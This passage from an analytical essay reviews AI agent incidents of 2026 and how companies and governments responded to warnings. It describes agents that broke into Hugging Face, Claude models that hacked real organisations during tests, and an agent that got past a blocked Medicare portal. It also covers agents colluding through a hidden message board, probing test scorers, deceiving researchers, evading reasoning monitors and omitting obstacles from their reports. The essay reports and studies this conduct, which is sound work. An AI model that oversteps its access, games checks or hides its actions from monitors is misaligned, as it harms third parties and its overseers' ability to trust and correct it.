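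The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level access to a group of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. The only customer content they read was five datasets apparently related to the tests, according to a company statement quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, by the security expert Schneier (2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company found no tampering with public models or datasets. The company had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators, so the main harm was probably the work of cleaning up.

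The number of agents made the attack much more effective. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 discovered a way to leave one another messages, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them joined the attack. Together they reached goals that none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

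If OpenAI launched 30,000 agents, the 1,200 were 4 per cent of them. At the same rate, a test with 25 agents would have produced one agent looking for a way to cheat, with no others to help it. At Hugging Face, running more agents also made each agent's misbehaviour more damaging, whereas the formula for total harm in the first section multiplies exposure by severity as if they were independent.

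Persistence also mattered. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they worked on a task. Two models took part, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The internal model did most of the damage. The two models were of comparable size, so size can't explain the difference, but persistence is arguably a capability in itself, because long tasks require it.

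OpenAI also reviewed one of the training runs behind the internal model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should not have shared, rose sharply. This is unusually direct evidence that errors grow more damaging as models become more capable. But it comes from a single run, in which OpenAI had sometimes rewarded agents for working around restrictions, so the rise may reflect those rewards more than greater capability.

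People's mistakes contributed at several points.

- In OpenAI's tests no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some were probably impossible. These made up 22 per cent of the tasks but 93 per cent of those discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as any other to come up there.
- OpenAI had given many agents the same login to the shared service, and they could leave messages there without breaking in.
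- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test but advised that they didn't need to stop it.
- In early July staff found that agents had taken control of the shared service. They fixed the flaws they knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response, and says the people leading incident response did not know how significant the message board was. Vaughan described a similar problem at NASA, which she called structural secrecy.

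OpenAI says the agents were looking for answers to the tests, but METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but reasoned that the scorer would reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never built that check. If so, the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking Hugging Face.

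The agents did little damage despite their extensive access, partly because their aim was narrow. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's analysis told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved fairly cautiously. METR's report provides the best available evidence on the agents' motives, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from it, and METR relied heavily on AI agents it calls "often-unreliable" to read the transcripts.

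In Wiener's terms, greater capability sped up the damage but also helped people learn of it sooner. The agents went from running code on one server to controlling machines in several parts of Hugging Face's network in under 13 hours. Hugging Face used AI to detect the intrusion and then to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of days. Safeguards on the commercial models it tried first blocked its requests because they could not distinguish the victim of an attack from an attacker, so it used an open-weight model instead.

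In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT users get. If this result holds up, missing safeguards did much to cause the damage, as they did with the Therac-25. But OpenAI ran the experiments after the incident and has an interest in showing that its products are safe.

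### Three break-ins during Anthropic's tests

After OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which its Claude models broke into real organisations. Each test asked the model to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target.

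| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs, one organisation) | Took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data | Recognised that the system was real, and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran, then used credentials stolen from a security company to get further into its systems | Noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation |
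| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a simple misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran the test environment. In the Opus 4.7 case, the fictional target also shared its name with a real company's website. Nobody monitored the tests closely enough to notice.

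Advanced hacking skill contributed little to the damage, since the models used basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords. Persistence contributed more, because a model that gave up easily would have done no damage. To publish its package, Mythos 5 needed an account, which required an email address, and it tried several ways of getting a phone number before it found an email provider that didn't ask for one. Mythos 5's ability to reason didn't prevent the mistake, since it took the date of 2026 on the systems as evidence that someone had staged them.

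The newest of the three models was the only one to stop by itself, as we would expect if more capable models understood their situation better. Anthropic cautions that the incidents were not a controlled comparison. Each model faced a different scenario, and the newest had broken into a company before it stopped.

Unusually, Anthropic reported the number of runs as well as the number of break-ins. There were six break-ins in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. But four of the six occurred in the same test, so the rate in a badly configured test could be far higher than this average. Anthropic calls the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. That seems a fair description of how the incidents began, but a less fair one of what Opus 4.7 did, since it carried on after recognising that the system was real.

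### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines when a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, blocked its access to some information. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent found a way around the block and opened files that were not public. OpenAI says the agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that there is no evidence it reached patient records. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that the agent also wrote files to an internal server, though nobody has said publicly what they contained.

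A simple program that collects statistics would normally have stopped when the portal refused its request. The agent persisted and was skilled enough to break in. The technical details are not public, so it is harder to say what people got wrong. The portal was an old system, and the minister responsible has since asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected one. The government hadn't noticed the intrusion. OpenAI discovered it on 11 August and took another 30 days to report it, by email to a public mailbox.

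Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) says the Medicare incident may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. It also lists seven other Australian data breaches since 2022. The smallest exposed the details of about 900,000 customers, and the largest, at the prescription service MediSecure, affected about 12.9 million people. On the evidence so far, the Medicare incident was remarkable because an AI agent carried it out, rather than for the damage it caused.

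### Has the damage become more severe?

In November 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. The airline's rules did not allow this, and it refused him the refund. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees. The chatbot could only give answers, so its error did harm only because a customer believed it, and a modest payment repaired most of the harm. The agents of 2026, by contrast, could break into an organisation without anyone there reading or believing anything they wrote.

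Agents can therefore do kinds of damage that the chatbot could not, but that doesn't mean more capable technologies generally do worse damage. Schneier asks how the Hugging Face attack differs from the Morris worm, a program that a graduate student released as an experiment in 1988. By a common estimate, the worm spread to 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet at the time. It was far simpler than any AI agent, and most of its harm came from the number of copies it made, which built up on the same machines until they slowed to a halt.

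Potential damage has grown more clearly than actual damage. At Hugging Face, agents changed a private code repository and could modify some of the company's computing infrastructure, but none of the altered code went live. With a different goal, they might have corrupted software that many other people use. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, published in Planned Obsolescence by a member of the independent investigation, calls the attack "a major warning shot". This seems right, since the agents were able to do more harm but had no reason to. OpenAI expects criminals to start using groups of agents this way. How much damage they would do also depends on defences, and the incident gives little evidence about how often such attacks would succeed.

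More incidents could also be happening because companies are running more agents, for longer and on more difficult tasks. Anthropic began its cybersecurity tests in February 2025, but the earliest of its three incidents dates from April 2026. Older models may have been less able to cause such incidents, or fewer tests may have been accidentally connected to the internet. To tell these explanations apart, we would need the number of accidentally connected tests for each model.

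Better disclosure has increased the number of known cases. Hugging Face noticed the attack on its own systems, and its public statement helped OpenAI to recognise its agents' role. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's search, which found all three break-ins within two days, the earliest about three months old. OpenAI's wider review found the Medicare incident. The Australian government and the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed nothing. If Hugging Face had missed the attack too, far fewer of 2026's incidents might have become known. Similar incidents may also have happened in earlier years without anyone looking for them.

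These cases are therefore good evidence that AI errors can now cause more severe damage, but they can't show that the average error has become more damaging. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Barkett and colleagues propose a system modelled on American aviation, where staff can report problems anonymously and without blame. Voluntary reports would reveal more near misses, but calculating an error rate would also require companies to publish how many agents they ran, for how long and with what permissions.

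## Warnings about AI and what companies and governments did

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their training after the break-ins of 2026. A company that stops only after its agents have broken into someone else's systems is responding to harm rather than heeding a warning, so the order of events matters. In these cases and in older ones, it also matters who gave the warning and when, whether they had the authority to stop anything, what the company or government then did, and whether there is evidence of commercial pressure.

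### A self-driving car in Arizona

On 13 March 2018 Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving programme, emailed several executives and lawyers that the test cars were routinely in accidents. He wrote that a car had been damaged nearly every other day in February, and that some of the human operators seemed poorly vetted or trained. He wanted Uber to scale back its testing. Five days later one of the cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The Information, a technology news site, reported on the email that December.

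The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. With each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict her path. It determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before the impact, then waited one second before responding. Uber had added this delay to prevent false alarms from making the car brake hard. It had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving.

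The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's inattention while she was looking at her phone. It also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and poor safety culture. In late 2017 Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one, so nobody was sitting beside the operator to notice that she was distracted.

Miller had identified the right weakness, but he had no authority to take the cars off the road, and the testing continued. Uber had only five days to reorganise the programme before the crash, though it suspended all its road tests within about a day afterwards. Miller's evidence may also have looked weaker at the time than it does now. The NTSB counted 37 crashes and similar incidents in the 18 months before Herzberg's death, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car. The New York Times reported that the team was preparing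 a demonstration ride for Uber's chief executive and aimed to offer a driverless service by the end of the year. This is evidence that the team faced a commercial deadline, but not that anyone weighed it against Miller's email.

### The OpenAI departures of 2024

In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, where they led research on controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI had publicly promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023. It dissolved the team after the resignations.

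In June, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 of them from OpenAI, published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies not to punish staff who raise safety concerns, and to give them an anonymous way to reach the board and regulators. Until that spring, departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped those terms after Vox reported them. It also set up a board committee on safety.

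OpenAI therefore heeded the complaint about silencing critics more clearly than the complaint about safety. The safety complaint is also harder to judge, because it alleges general neglect and doesn't predict a particular accident. Barkett and colleagues recommend that companies record each safety objection, answer it in writing and refer it to someone outside the chain of managers who want to release the product. This would force staff to say exactly what they expect to go wrong, and create the complete record of warnings that a fair study needs.

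### The flattering update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, conspicuously flattering. The updated model endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

According to OpenAI's account, published that May, some expert testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, and users in small trials seemed to like the new version. OpenAI had no test for flattery, although staff had discussed the risk. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

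The user trials were a poor check on this fault because people tend to like flattery. That preference helped the update to pass, and it had also helped to cause the fault, because OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The testers, like Boisjoly at Thiokol, couldn't quantify their concern.

OpenAI's account mentions no deadline and no rival. Users' approval is worth money, but managers could have relied on the trials only because they wanted to please users. To judge the decision, we would also need to know how often testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out fine. OpenAI said it would let problems with a model's behaviour block future releases even when its metrics look good. The warning was heeded in one sense, since OpenAI withdrew the update within days, but the testers' concerns had not been enough and it acted only after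 the public complained.

### A pledge to pause

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped this pledge. It would now pause for lack of safeguards only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic's decision shows commercial pressure more plainly than any other in this section, because its condition refers to rivals. Under Barkett and colleagues' test for policy revisions, that would be a sign of normalization. But Anthropic could defend the decision using the racing model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which extra care by one team can backfire if a less careful rival overtakes it.

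Six months later Anthropic did pause some of its work. Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, report that it had previously said it would not need to pause if its safety rules were followed. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Anthropic temporarily halted some reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Anthropic had given up its promise to pause but could still choose to, and it did so after its models had broken into three organisations.

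### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI did not stop any work after the monitoring alert of 27 June 2026, but it did after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI says that right after the attack it halted research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then decided one by one which could resume. It also suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), smaller training runs and work on products continued, while the largest planned runs stayed on hold.

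OpenAI paused the training run partly because of the attack and partly because of early evidence that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's rules, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) says that one way for a model to reach this level is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The rules then call for a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified strong enough safeguards. A threshold like this is a warning that the company agreed in advance to heed, and it can apply before anyone is harmed.

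The threshold slowed OpenAI down for a while. OpenAI formally placed Astra at the Critical level on 1 September. By 27 October it was selling GPT-6.1 Terra, another model at that level, to ordinary subscribers, and offering it to developers at half the price of the previous version. OpenAI says Terra has the protections it built for Astra, and if those work, the threshold served its purpose.

The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access despite the repairs OpenAI had made since July. This time, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its own research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's finding that the agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws they found and resumed training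 on 1 October.

Outsiders have not confirmed that the repairs were sufficient. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a separate pilot review by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found a flaw that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

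The cost of the pauses is uncertain. OpenAI refers to "great cost and delays", and The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports the company's claim that the September pause hurt it competitively. The only outside figure comes from experts who told Fortune that the computing power for investigating the Hugging Face attack cost $4 million to $15 million. The higher figure is about 0.001 per cent of the $1.25 trillion that investors thought OpenAI was worth by November. The lost time probably cost far more, but nobody outside the company can calculate how much.

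Other companies had similar incidents, and it isn't clear that they slowed down. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Google disclosed in September, after an inquiry by The Wall Street Journal, that its Gemini AI had broken into three companies in May. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google then released four new Gemini models between mid-October and 18 November. Google may have changed its testing without announcing it.

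### The release that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra before its planned October release. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and took actions outside its assigned tasks. KTVU attributes the decision to concerns raised by OpenAI's own researchers, so in this case managers acted on a warning from staff.

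OpenAI waited about seven weeks despite strong commercial pressure, then released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, two days before Anthropic's shares began trading. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes a heated contest with Anthropic for business customers while OpenAI was raising money. It's hard to say how much the summer's incidents had prepared managers to listen, but the same concerns might have had less effect a year earlier.

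It is also unclear how much safer the replacement is. OpenAI had said that GPT-6.1 fell short in staying within its authority and in reporting its work to users. The blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's test results for the new model in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended, but it was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work, which sounds close to one of the faults in GPT-6.1. In some tests it was also better at evading the monitoring of its written reasoning. Because OpenAI compared it with GPT-6 rather than the shelved model, the results don't show what OpenAI achieved in the seven weeks.

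We know about the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra because a newspaper reported it and OpenAI confirmed it. Companies probably delay other models for safety reasons without the public learning of it, so warnings may be heeded more often than the public record suggests.

### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published on 24 November, reported concerns from more than two dozen sources. NDTV Profit's *Will Be Able To Trick Us* gives some details. Researchers feared that more capable models would learn to manipulate the rewards used in training, and people familiar with internal tests said some models already showed signs of hiding their reasoning. Some staff questioned whether development should continue at all. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company could delay or withhold a release even at a commercial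 cost.

Six days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. It had also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse. The delay predated the news story. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that Anthropic had told investors on 26 October that it was delaying a new model for more than a month. The staff may still have influenced the delay, since they may have been raising the same concerns internally for longer.

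Amodei says no specific incident caused the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, notes that Amodei gave two reasons in his September essay for changing his mind about the pace of AI: the attack on Hugging Face, and the fact that AI systems had started helping to build their successors. The delay seems to be a precaution against future harm, made easier to justify by an incident at another company.

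The six-week delay is small compared with the recent speedup in development. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If the delay eliminated six full weeks of progress in a year, Anthropic would still be improving its models at about 1.8 times the earlier pace (2 × 46/52). Amodei counters that six weeks is substantial when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

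Anthropic also promised not to use any new frontier model for research on improving future models in the first 14 days after training it. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the gap to pressure from investors. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested waits of 14 and 60 days in a forecasting group's model of AI progress. In that model, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays were this short because researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had written of gaining an extra year or two. The result depends on the forecasting model, but it gives some support to Häggström's view, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the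 frontier* (2026), that the 14-day promise is hopelessly inadequate.

Both companies have also supported an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Bloomberg notes that they spoke in favour of pacing development after reporting a series of incidents. Supporting a letter requires very little of a company, so it is much weaker evidence that a warning was heeded than delaying a model.

### Governments

The American government has mostly left these decisions to the companies. In September 2026 the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which they promised to "self-police", according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*. President Trump refused to slow AI development. The White House also agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. All this came after the summer's break-ins, so the government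 too was responding to incidents, and its response was mild.

Governments can also have reasons to hurry. Barkett and colleagues observe that governments have framed AI as a matter of national security and economic survival, which puts them under much the same pressure as a company with a close rival. Some American politicians want to go much further than the accord. Tom's Hardware mentions a congresswoman's call for a ban on superintelligence and Senator Bernie Sanders' proposal of a 20-year prison sentence for developing it. At the state level, Illinois has a law on auditing AI companies.

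### Do the companies' warnings serve their own interests?

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, argues that Amodei's proposals would protect the companies that are already ahead. According to Freedom Bunker, he thinks that regulating laboratories with large legal teams would let them write the rules and then keep everyone else out. Rules for frontier models would not apply to most start-ups today, but they would make it more expensive for one to catch up. A warning can also work as advertising, because calling a model too dangerous to release implies that it is very capable.

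Tech Trenches adds that Anthropic described the same delay to investors as a risk and later to the public as leadership on safety. No outsider can check the original date or decide when the work is finished. Anthropic's shares closed up 15.9 per cent on the day of Amodei's essay, but a major stock index was adding the company that day and funds that follow the index had to buy, so the rise doesn't show that investors reward caution.

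Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* makes nearly the opposite complaint about an earlier essay by Amodei, arguing that his proposals, which began with transparency and left binding rules for later, were far too weak for dangers he expected within one or two years. He may not have fully believed his own warnings, or he may have asked for what he thought Congress might pass. In his November essay, he asks for more, including mandatory testing and a legal speed limit.

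The main reply is that a warning can be both self-serving and true. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. Tech Trenches cites one example, Amodei's claim that holding back the Mythos model from February to June probably lost Anthropic a significant part of a lead of several months. Even Tech Trenches, a critic, believes that something was delayed in November, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk. Self-interest also explains employees' warnings less well, because employees who own shares stand to gain from fast growth and so have a financial reason to keep quiet.

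A sincere company and a self-interested one should act differently when caution would put them at a disadvantage to their rivals. Anthropic's record on that test is mixed, since it dropped its pledge in February but delayed a model in the autumn. The blogger thezvi similarly concludes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes doesn't. OpenAI now calls for shared standards so that careful companies don't fall behind, which would remove the disadvantage and make this test of sincerity impossible.

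Outside checks would make the companies' claims easier to believe. Amodei admits in his September essay that Anthropic chooses what its risk reports include and leave out. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose audits at four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do this. Brundage and colleagues also want audits to cover models that a company uses only internally. This is relevant because OpenAI and Anthropic paused over what their models did in training and testing, where the public could not see them.

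The table applies the opening questions to each case.

| Case | Who warned, and could they stop it? | What happened | Warning or incident first? | Evidence of commercial pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | A manager, five days before; no | Testing continued until a death | Warning, not heeded in time | A deadline and a planned demonstration |
| OpenAI departures and letter, 2024 | Senior researchers and other staff; no | OpenAI dropped its gagging terms and set up a safety committee | Warning, partly heeded | Alleged by those who left |
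| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Some expert testers; no | Released, then withdrawn within days | Warning, heeded only after release | Indirect: users liked it |
| Anthropic's policy, February 2026 | No specific warning | Pledge to pause dropped | Neither | Strong: the new condition refers to rivals |
| OpenAI's pauses, July to October 2026 | A monitoring alert in June; staff let the tests go on | Two weeks in summer, 11 days in autumn; both over | Incident, plus a capability threshold | Pressure to resume is likely but undocumented |
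| Anthropic's summer pause, 2026 | The models' own break-ins | Some training halted temporarily | Incident | None documented for the pause |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI's researchers; managers decided | Shelved; a successor followed in seven weeks | Warning, after earlier incidents | Rivalry and fundraising, but OpenAI waited |
| Anthropic's delay, November 2026 | Amodei, who had the authority, and staff, who did not | Pretraining moved to January at the earliest | Warning, after incidents elsewhere | Investors and rivals; the wait is shorter than he recommends |
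| US government, September 2026 | Company heads and former staff; no | Voluntary accord, no slowdown | Incident | Rivalry between states more than sales |
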